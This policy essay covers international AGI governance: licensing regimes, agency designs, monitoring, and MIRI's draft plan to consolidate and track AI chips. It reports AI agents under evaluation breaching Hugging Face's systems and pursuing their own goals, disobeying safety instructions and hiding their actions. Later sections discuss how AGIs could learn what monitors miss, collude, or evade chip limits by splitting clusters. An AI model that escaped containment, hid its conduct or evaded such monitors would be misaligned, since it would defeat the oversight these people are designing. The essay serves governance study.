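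ICAO audits how well governments oversee aviation but does not license airlines itself. Other governments can restrict flights from a country with poor oversight. Trager and colleagues proposed that states similarly refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to export specialised chips to them. National customs officers could enforce these rules, so the UN would not need police powers. Weak aviation oversight eventually becomes obvious because accidents are hard to hide and investigators usually publish the causes, but a carelessly granted AGI licence might produce no public sign of trouble until the harm was severe.

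### The exemption for military AGI

The Delphi study's questions about licensing covered only nonmilitary AGI, and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted its proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on peaceful activities because the NPT forbids nuclear weapons in most of the countries they inspect, which makes missing material suspicious. But the rules let a state withdraw material from safeguards to fuel a naval reactor, which leaves a gap.

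No comparable treaty bans military AGI. A government could transfer a project to its defence ministry, and the agency would have no grounds to object. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and for an army, so inspectors could not tell whether it was military by examining it. One panellist saw a contradiction between licensing only nonmilitary systems and trying to prevent an arms race, an aim the panel had strongly supported. The military exemption would make that aim very hard to achieve.

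The military exemption would make the agency easier for governments to join, and a civilian regime could still reduce accidents and criminal misuse. A panellist suggested a parallel military programme under the Security Council. Licensing could instead cover the training of every AGI, whoever paid for it, and exempt only military use of the finished system. But auditors would then need access to military computing centres, and governments that insist on the exemption are unlikely to allow that.

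### Slowness and politics

One Delphi panellist wrote of the UN bodies that might govern AGI that "all existing institutions are dangerously slow," and the record gives some support to this. The advisory body proposed a policy dialogue in September 2024, and the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records its opening session 22 months later, in July 2026. The dialogue cannot bind anyone. According to Belfield, the IAEA agreed its model for comprehensive inspections about thirteen years after its founding. The experts who advised the Council of Presidents thought AGI might arrive before 2030.

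Belfield responds that an AI agency could start small. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and an AI agency could likewise begin by checking whether companies had kept their published commitments. National authorities could also start licensing before any UN agency existed, and a framework convention could leave technical limits to protocols that are quicker to amend. Panellists proposed deadlines for decisions when members disagree. These measures would let work begin sooner, but intrusive inspections would still need the consent of the governments concerned, which procedural changes cannot speed up.

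Panellists also feared that states would politicise the agency. Refusing a certificate would mean publicly judging another government's competence, and allies might protect one another. The agency could limit this by having professional auditors publish their findings before member states voted. Supporters of the UN reply that smaller groups are political too, because they leave most countries out. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. Those 118 countries might more readily accept rules they had helped to write.

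Putting scientists in charge would not end the disagreements. Bengio, whom Glenn quotes in the May 2026 slides, described the UN's scientific panel as much more worried about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power than about losing control of AI. Some members, including ordinary academics as well as people with ties to industry, resisted discussing loss of control because they considered it too hypothetical. An AGI agency that drew on the same range of experts would have to settle which dangers a licence should cover before it could certify a national licensing procedure.

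## Dividing the work among several bodies

A new UN agency would take years to recruit people who could write technical standards, handle trade disputes and run aid programmes as well as certify licensing. The multi-agency model would keep a UN AGI agency in the lead and pass some functions to the ITU, the WTO and UNDP, which already have staff and members. The Millennium Project did not specify those functions when it put the model to its Delphi panel. The obvious split, based on the three bodies' current work, is technical standards for the ITU, trade for the WTO and development for UNDP.

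### What the ITU, the WTO and UNDP could do

The ITU is the UN's specialised agency for telecommunications. Its Radio Regulations, which divide up radio frequencies and satellite orbits, are a treaty that binds its members. Its technical standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into national law, and standards for AGI would have the same status. The ITU could agree a common format for incident reports, for the logs AGI users would keep and for the signal by which an AGI identifies itself to other systems. It usually works on making equipment from different suppliers compatible, but it has no inspectors to send to a developer and little experience of testing whether a model deceives people. The International Organization for Standardization and other bodies also write AI standards. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed an exchange that would keep a register of standards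 and identify gaps, but did not choose between the organisations that write them.

The WTO's rules have more legal force. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their regulations for goods on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary ITU standard could become hard for governments to ignore. But AGI would mostly cross borders as an online service, and the WTO has weaker rules on technical standards for services.

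Trade law could also hinder enforcement. The WTO's main agreement on goods forbids most import and export bans, so governments would need an exception to impose the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed for uncertified countries. One exception allows measures necessary to protect human life, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Another lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in listed circumstances, such as arms trading or an emergency in international relations.

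Members disagree about who decides whether those circumstances exist. The United States has long held that each government judges for itself. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that panels can review a government's claim, and in 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. If each government judges for itself, one could enforce an AGI treaty with a chip embargo without fear of legal challenge, but another could shut out a competitor's safe AGI on the same grounds. Under panel review, an embargo might fail because nobody could prove an emergency before the dangerous system existed.

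Whichever reading a panel adopts, the losing government can keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, when it lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not join. The WTO also acts only when one government complains about another, and it can't license, inspect or stop a developer.

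UNDP has the least legal power of the three. It is a programme of the General Assembly with no treaty of its own, it depends on voluntary contributions, and it works in a country only with the government's consent. It could help governments draft licensing laws, train the officials who apply them and pay for access to AGI in schools and clinics, but it could not set rules for anyone or promise access to systems owned by companies or other states.

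The AGI agency would therefore keep the two hardest jobs, verification and enforcement. One Delphi panellist noted that states had struggled to control land mines and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, even though inspectors can physically examine them, and expected AGI to be much harder to control.

### An incident under the multi-agency model

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they have done.

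Suppose that, under the multi-agency model, a similar breach began at a licensed AGI developer and harmed a company in another country. The company would complain to its own government, which has no authority over the developer. The developer would report to the authority that licensed it, whose officials might be slow to publicise a failure they had helped to cause. If the UN agency certified only procedures, it might not learn of the breach until that authority chose to report it. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed that governments share incidents voluntarily, and only those that stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies to respond. A breach that engineers stopped within a day would not qualify, though it might be a valuable warning.

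Next, investigators would look for the cause. Suppose the ITU had published a standard for isolating AI agents during tests, the developer had followed it, the national authority had checked this and the UN agency had certified the authority's procedure. The agents would have got out even though everyone had done their job. The ITU could revise its standard, but it would have no duty to investigate the accident. The scientific panel's two explanations, the agents' behaviour and the faulty isolation, would also fall to different organisations. The ITU might reasonably regard the behaviour as the real problem and leave it to the AGI agency, while the AGI agency might reasonably blame the isolation and wait for the ITU.

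The victim's government might then ban the developer's services. The developer's government could call this protectionism, point to the valid licence and bring a case at the WTO. The WTO panel would want the AGI agency's opinion on whether the system was safe, but the agency could not give one until it had finished its investigation. Meanwhile, clinics in a third country might be using the same AGI through a UNDP project. UNDP would know what the clinics would lose if the authority suspended the licence, but it would have no say in the decision.

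One remedy is to require the lead agency to open a file on every serious cross-border incident, with a deadline, and to require the other bodies to answer its questions. The procedure would need a threshold for "serious". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a count of AI incidents that rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The four organisations would also have to agree on the procedure, which could be difficult because each has its own governing body and some states might belong to the ITU and the WTO but not to the AGI agency.

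Under aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes opens the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed or built the aircraft may take part. An AI agent can do damage in several countries at once while running in another, so location is a poor guide to who should investigate. A treaty could put the country that licensed the developer in charge and guarantee the victims' countries a role in the investigation, with the UN agency taking over if the licensing country failed to act.

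### Separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI

A single UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI would avoid disputes between organisations, since one director could settle disagreements between the divisions. It would also reserve staff and money for AGI that a general AI agency might spend on more immediate problems. In the Delphi panel, 49% gave a 9 or 10 to clearly distinguishing the governance of AGI from that of narrow AI.

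A system can cross the boundary between narrow AI and AGI after it has been classified. If the agency had set its AGI threshold at 90% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra would have belonged to the narrow division with the testers' standard software (a score of 62.7%) and to the AGI division with the adapter (99.9%).

Suppose the narrow division approved a model in March, and in June a customer added software that let it plan and work alone for days. The narrow division would not have tested the new abilities, and the AGI division would have had no part in the original tests. Until the divisions agreed on how to classify the system, the customer could keep using it under the easier rules. Developers would also have a reason to report test results from settings that kept a model below the threshold.

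The survey's version of this agency put frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, in the narrow division. The staff with less reason to watch for AGI would therefore oversee the systems most likely to become it. The AGI division might have nothing to supervise until one of those systems became AGI, and so might lack experience when it was most needed. Panellists also foresaw jealousy between the divisions and conflicting styles of regulation, and one thought the distinction would become irrelevant once AGI emerged. Another thought the overlap between the two fields was a reason to keep both divisions in one agency.

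The agency could send every system above a lower, measurable threshold to both divisions, and apply the stricter rules until they agreed. This would deal with the delay, but both divisions would be examining the same frontier models. The separation would still make sense for plainly narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays, because the AGI specialists would never have to examine them.

### The TransInstitution and its monitors

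The survey did not specify how many seats governments, companies, academics and civil society groups would each have in the TransInstitution, or who would choose their representatives. One panellist expected settling these questions to be harder than the technical work. Another suggested a governing board of governments and intergovernmental organisations, advised by two councils, one of technical experts and academics and one from industry. That would leave the decisions with governments, much as in an ordinary agency.

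Each member country of the International Labour Organization sends two delegates from its government, one from its employers and one from its workers, and each delegate votes independently. An AGI body modeled on this would benefit from AI companies' knowledge of their own systems, but the companies would be voting on rules for their own products.

Based on the panel's list of requirements, one of the TransInstitution's narrow AI systems might check that AGIs identify themselves as AI, while others might read users' logs, track chip sales and electricity use, or look for early signs of superintelligence. Software can easily compare a data centre's electricity use with the declared figure, but other tasks require judgement. One panellist argued that narrow AI could handle well-defined indicators, but that deciding whether an AGI had broken an ethical rule means deciding what the ethical principle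 requires. A system that could do this reliably might no longer be narrow.

People at the TransInstitution and in national agencies would also have to deal with the systems' reports, which one panellist compared to a single person handling all the world's air traffic. Suppose AGIs carried out a million tasks a day, one task in 10,000 broke a rule, and a monitor flagged 99% of the violations and 1% of the harmless tasks. It would catch 99 of the 100 violations and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 105 people working eight hours a day. Ignoring most alarms would save labour but give a dangerous system a good chance of going unnoticed.

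Somebody must also check the monitors. Staff could plant known violations and count how many each monitor caught, though this tests only for misconduct people have already imagined. A second monitor helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two monitors that each miss 1% of violations would then both miss only 0.01%, but two built on the same model might miss nearly all the same violations. An AGI might also learn what the monitors overlook. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them.

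One Delphi panellist suggested having millions of AGIs monitor one another. That would solve the shortage of staff, but it assumes that the AGIs would not collude and that people could tell if they did. It would be more cautious to use monitors from several suppliers and keep their exact tests secret from AGI developers, but this would be difficult to maintain in a body where those developers had seats.

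### The institutions that exist in late 2026

While experts debated these designs, governments set up several institutions with overlapping purposes. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI governance bodies and agreements, including an organisation that China was then proposing. The table gives the scores for four of them.

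| Institution | Who may join | Breadth of membership (0 to 1) | Orientation (−2 to +3) | Machinery (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |

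The machinery score counts how many of five features are in place: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. To measure orientation, Guey and colleagues scored the emphasis on several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, then calculated (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety). Adding rights and safety together hides a difference that matters for AGI, because a body could do much to protect privacy and nothing to prevent loss of control.

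The UN's scientific panel of 40 experts assesses evidence on nonmilitary AI, but does not prescribe policy or inspect anyone. It first met on 3 March 2026. It released a preliminary report on 1 July covering seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its brief on the Hugging Face breach followed in September. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political realities.

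The Global Dialogue, where governments and others discuss AI policy, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI there, along with a network to help countries build their AI capacity, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had recommended versions of both in 2024. Guterres is stepping down, so his successor will have to make them work.

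Premier Li Qiang announced China's plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, but the organisation was not yet fully operating, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

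WAICO would score higher on machinery today, because the agreement covers its structure, decision procedures and membership. Its first priority is to help developing countries acquire AI skills and services through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role. CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) adds that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. WAICO could therefore share the benefits of AGI, but members who joined expecting no unnecessary constraints would probably resist any attempt to make it a licensing authority.

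The Council of Europe's convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and creates legal duties for the countries that ratify it. It excludes national defence, lets countries exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. A laboratory could therefore build and test an AGI before most of the duties applied.

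Some national AI institutes have the technical skill that the other three institutions lack. The United States promoted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, whose members test frontier models together. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network isn't based on a treaty, so it can't require a developer to submit a model for testing or a member to act on the results.

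### Centralisation or fragmentation

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them. In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of environmental, trade and security agreements to ask whether AI should have one central institution or a regime complex. A central body can have more political power, avoid duplicated work and spare governments from sending diplomats to dozens of forums. But it may be slow and brittle, and it faces a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules put countries off joining and weak rules achieve little. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warned that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation.

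WAICO and the UN's panel and dialogue illustrate that trade-off. Governments created all three within about two years, but none has the power to restrict AI development. So how quickly they were created is weak evidence that governments could quickly set up an agency with the right to inspect laboratories.

Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them. This can be useful when one institution is deadlocked. Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge the rules of existing ones. WAICO offers countries that the Western-led initiatives left out a seat and perhaps better access to AI. But a government could also cite its membership as proof of responsible conduct while avoiding any body that might inspect its developers. According to Xinhua's *Mankind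 creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that China launched in 2023, rather than presenting it as a rival to the UN.

In a report for the World Internet Conference, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and universities in several countries, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh favour a framework centred on the UN. They argue that national and regional rules cannot effectively constrain a technology whose risks cross borders. This is a good argument for common rules, but several institutions could apply them if each had a clear role. At present, their roles are often unclear. Guey and colleagues cite a survey by Geith and colleagues, who found only weak differences in function among more than a hundred AI governance institutions.

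Ho and colleagues propose a clearer division of labour among four complementary institutions. A commission would build scientific consensus, a governance organisation would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a third body would spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project would do safety research. The UN's scientific panel resembles the commission. WAICO and the planned UN fund cover part of the work on access, and the network of national institutes does some of the technical research. The governance organisation, which would deal most directly with a dangerous AGI project, has no real counterpart.

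The case for centralisation is strongest for that missing work. If two bodies both train officials in Kenya, they waste some money, but if each expects the other to deal with an escaped AI system, nobody may stop it. A single body could have the power to inspect developers and the duty to investigate incidents, while several others continued to assess the science, write standards and provide aid. Keeping the scientists separate would also let them criticise the inspectors. The central body would have a narrower mandate than a full UN AI agency, but the United States and China would still have to let its inspectors in.

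## Moving AI chips into supervised computing centres

An agency with the right to inspect AI developers would first have to know where their chips are. Consolidating the chips in supervised computing centres would make this easier. The most detailed plan for doing so is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American organisation that considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues would use consolidation to stop anyone from training more powerful models, whereas in the Delphi survey's version, countries would share the chips.

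### What the draft permits

Four of the draft's fifteen articles deal directly with computing. Article IV limits training, Article V gathers the existing chips, Article VI tracks new ones, and Article VII lets inspectors check how the chips are being used. According to MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026), authority would rest with an Executive Council made up initially, and perhaps permanently, of the United States and China. The Council would act only by consensus and would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections. In an emergency the head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

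Under Article IV, anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without telling the technical body. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to report the training code, the data and the expected FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft prohibits larger runs, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. People could keep using existing models of any size, but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

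The prohibited range starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a training run that size at around a million dollars. The largest run listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need. It also expects better algorithms to get more out of each FLOP, so the draft restricts some research as well.

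### Why 16 chips

A limit on FLOP is useful only if inspectors can watch enough of the chips. Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a very fast connection or work together on a task over a network.

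At half speed and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform about 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. They would need about 2,000 years to match Grok 4's training.

Critics of the threshold use that last figure to argue that 16 is too strict. In their view, an agreement could allow any cluster that would take decades to repeat a training run as large as Grok 4's, because runs of that size have not caused a catastrophe. Even with algorithms ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would need about 50 years. Memory is also an obstacle, since 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total and the parameters alone of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

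Scher and colleagues judge the threshold against 10²⁴ FLOP instead, since they are not confident that every run smaller than Grok 4's would be safe. They also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Major laboratories now widely use it for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. With 8-bit arithmetic, 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. MIRI considers a two-year run unprecedented and thinks others might detect it. With 64 chips, the same run would take six months.

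Whether 16 chips is the right limit therefore depends mostly on whether 10²⁴ FLOP is. If negotiators were willing to allow runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, they could raise the cluster limit to 160 chips, and a violator would still need two years to reach the new threshold. The higher limit would also make inspectors' job easier, because MIRI concedes that clusters of about 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. A group could also try to evade the 16-chip limit by keeping 15 H100s at each of ten addresses. The draft would treat these as a single cluster if they worked together, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. If the link between sites didn't slow the work, the 150 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eleven weeks.

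A panellist in The Millennium Project's Delphi survey objected that anyone with a high-end gaming computer can already develop AI. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines. One H100 would take 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a home computer would take roughly 100 to 300 years. This answers the objection for training, but a home computer can already run a small trained model, and the draft would not prevent that.

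### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which could break the limits fastest and are hardest to hide. The table gives their schedule. Its training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
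| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | None |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | None | None |

Governments would order every owner of a covered cluster to report it, then compare the reports with sales records from server manufacturers and from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. If a distributor had sold 5,000 chips to a firm that reported only 2,000, inspectors would visit the firm. Governments could also pay owners to report their chips, and buy broken chips so that nobody repaired them in secret.

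Electricity use can be checked without relying on anyone's honesty. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads roughly double the power a data centre needs. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore use about 14 megawatts, and satellites could detect its substation and waste heat. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting aluminium smelters too, since a government could hide a data centre in a building that already has a huge power supply. But 16 H100s need only about 22 kilowatts, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary business's electricity use. To find clusters that small, the authorities would have to rely on sales records, informers, interviews with technicians and undercover purchases.

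These methods work best when the government wants to find the chips. A government with a secret project would control the police and could pressure the firms that keep the records. Other countries would have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and any sales data they could obtain abroad. The draft also lets them request inspections at short notice, but they would need some idea of where to look.

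Smuggled chips are a particular weakness because official records show them in the wrong country or with the wrong owner. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. More recently, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s. If gathered in one place, they could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three hours.

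The draft's deadlines are inconsistent. Article V gives governments 120 days to find, register and consolidate every covered cluster, but the schedule in the appendix allows two years for those with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents. The longer period seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of that size to be difficult to find. A government that missed the 120-day deadline would breach the agreement even if it was doing its best, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was incompetent or hiding clusters.

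### Registering, moving and tracking them

The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Before moving any AI chips, they would give 14 days' notice and need the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues took the idea of declaring assets from arms control. Under the START treaty, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were.

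A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it was, under private ownership, once inspectors had added cameras, seals and other security. Most clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The draft sets no maximum number of sites, but the technical body could demand further consolidation if there were too many to monitor. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours of leaving an international airport.

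Future chips might make this move unnecessary by securely reporting their own location and use. Drawing on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, Scher and colleagues expect such mechanisms to take two to five years to develop, plus more time to build them into new chips or add them to old ones. Until then, they see physically consolidating the chips as the only feasible option short of destroying them.

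Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Most stages of production involve few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines these plants need, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. China has its own emerging supply chain, which inspectors would have to cover separately. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already admits nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

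Even a few factories can produce a large number of chips. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Inspectors would have had to log almost 9,000 a day from that supplier alone. Serial numbers and automatic scanning would make this manageable, as they do for other valuable goods, but inspectors would still have to track each chip through packaging, server assembly and delivery.

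The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but the Executive Council would have to approve each transfer of equipment. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a country that joined the agreement, built a chip factory and then withdrew could keep making its own for much longer. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

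### How many chips there are, and who owns them

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the stock has grown at the same rate, it reached about 24 million in July and about 35 million by December. Epoch AI's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres had a capacity of about 12 million H100s in July, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a higher total of about 44 million, though some of those sites were still under construction. A mid-year figure between 24 and 44 million seems reasonable.

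The stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so at any time about 60% of it is less than a year old. Even so, Scher and colleagues argue that it would not be enough to track new chips and let the old ones wear out, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. If inspectors found 99% of a stock of 24 million, the missing 240,000 could be used to repeat Grok 4's training in about 24 days. Whoever had them would need to put them in a few large sites, which satellites could probably find, or scatter them and accept slower training.

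Concentrated ownership would make this easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs, mostly from these five. All five companies are American, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. American officials could therefore register most of the world's AI chips by dealing with a few companies, but China would have to trust them to do it honestly or send its own inspectors.

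Much less is known about the remaining owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the stock to a mixed group of other customers, and its estimates for Chinese companies leave out smuggled chips. The estimates are based on company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports, and the top of the range for chip sales is typically twice the bottom. Inspectors with access to the chipmakers' records would get more accurate counts, but a small discrepancy in the records could still represent hundreds of thousands of chips.

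### What consolidation would cost

A recent data centre provides a rough estimate of what new supervised centres would cost. According to Epoch AI, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the chips. If the world had 30 million H100-equivalents and 5% of them were in clusters that had to move, building centres for those 1.5 million from scratch would cost $75 billion at this rate. The actual cost should be well below that because the owners would bring their own chips.

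Switching chips off could cost more than moving them. Article VII requires owners to power down any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. At $50,000 each, 30 million H100-equivalents are worth $1.5 trillion. If they last four years, each idle month wastes about $31 billion of that value, before counting lost revenue. Three idle months would cost more than building all the new centres in the example. These losses are a strong reason to test inspection methods and install inspection equipment before the agreement takes effect, as Scher and colleagues recommend.

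Inspectors would be cheap by comparison. Even 100 at each of the 60 largest sites, at $200,000 a year per inspector, would cost $1.2 billion a year.

These sums exclude the value of the models that developers could no longer build. Companies bought many of the chips to train better models and sell access to them, so a ban would remove much of the reason for the investment. One Delphi panellist objected that consolidation would eliminate these profits. The US government might have to pay compensation if it took control of private chips, because the Fifth Amendment requires payment when the state takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt the industry and financial markets, but argue that the risk of extinction justifies it.

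### Chips that serve ordinary users

Many of these chips are used to answer questions from the public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half for research and training and about half for inference, serving around a billion people. The draft covers inference chips because their owners could switch them to training. The half that served OpenAI's users could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 minutes.

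Most chatbot users would notice little on the first day, because existing models would keep running in the same buildings. The change would be greater for organisations with their own hardware. A hospital with three servers of eight H100s each would have a covered cluster, and would probably have to move it and send patients' data to a distant site. Some organisations keep computers on their own premises to avoid sending data elsewhere. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as intelligence agencies', but foreign governments might suspect that the most secretive sites were also the most dangerous.

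According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), demand for inference already exceeds supply, so customers would quickly notice any interruption. But a halt to frontier training would free many chips. If OpenAI had moved all its 2025 research capacity to inference, it could have roughly doubled its service to users. Companies could make that switch only if inspectors could confirm that the chips were no longer being used for training.

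The draft lets old models keep running because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if, before the agreement began, developers trained a model that could largely automate AI research, governments would also have to control inference, with more invasive measures. Models have improved greatly since then, and the draft exempts any model that exists when it enters into force, so negotiators starting today could not assume that continued inference was safe.

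### Sharing access, and the danger of concentration

The Delphi survey did not specify what member countries could use the shared chips for, so members might use them to train an AGI. Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep their chips and would not have to share them with other countries. The main incentive to join is that members could own and make AI chips under supervision, while non-members generally could not buy them. A poor country without chips would gain protection from superintelligence but would not be guaranteed a share of the computing power.

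The Delphi version would also need more construction and more trust. If the existing sites became the shared centres, most of the chips would remain in the United States. Spreading them among several regions would mean moving working data centres and their power supplies across borders, at a cost closer to the full $50,000 per H100-equivalent. One panellist feared that consolidation would entrench a few privileged companies, and another that it would widen the gap between countries inside and outside the treaty. A third preferred to track sales, shipments and energy use instead. The MIRI draft would also track all three, but its designers doubt that tracking is enough without physical access to the chips.

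One panellist called so many chips in a few places a "very juicy" target for hackers, and thought protecting them would require the best cyber security on earth. Thieves would be more interested in the models than the chips, and a supervised centre with many tenants might hold several companies' models at once. Inspectors from rival countries would also have access. The draft bars them from taking data or storage devices away from a training site, but they could still remember what they had seen. Another panellist raised the concern that the host government might use local law to compel a centre to hand over foreign users' data.

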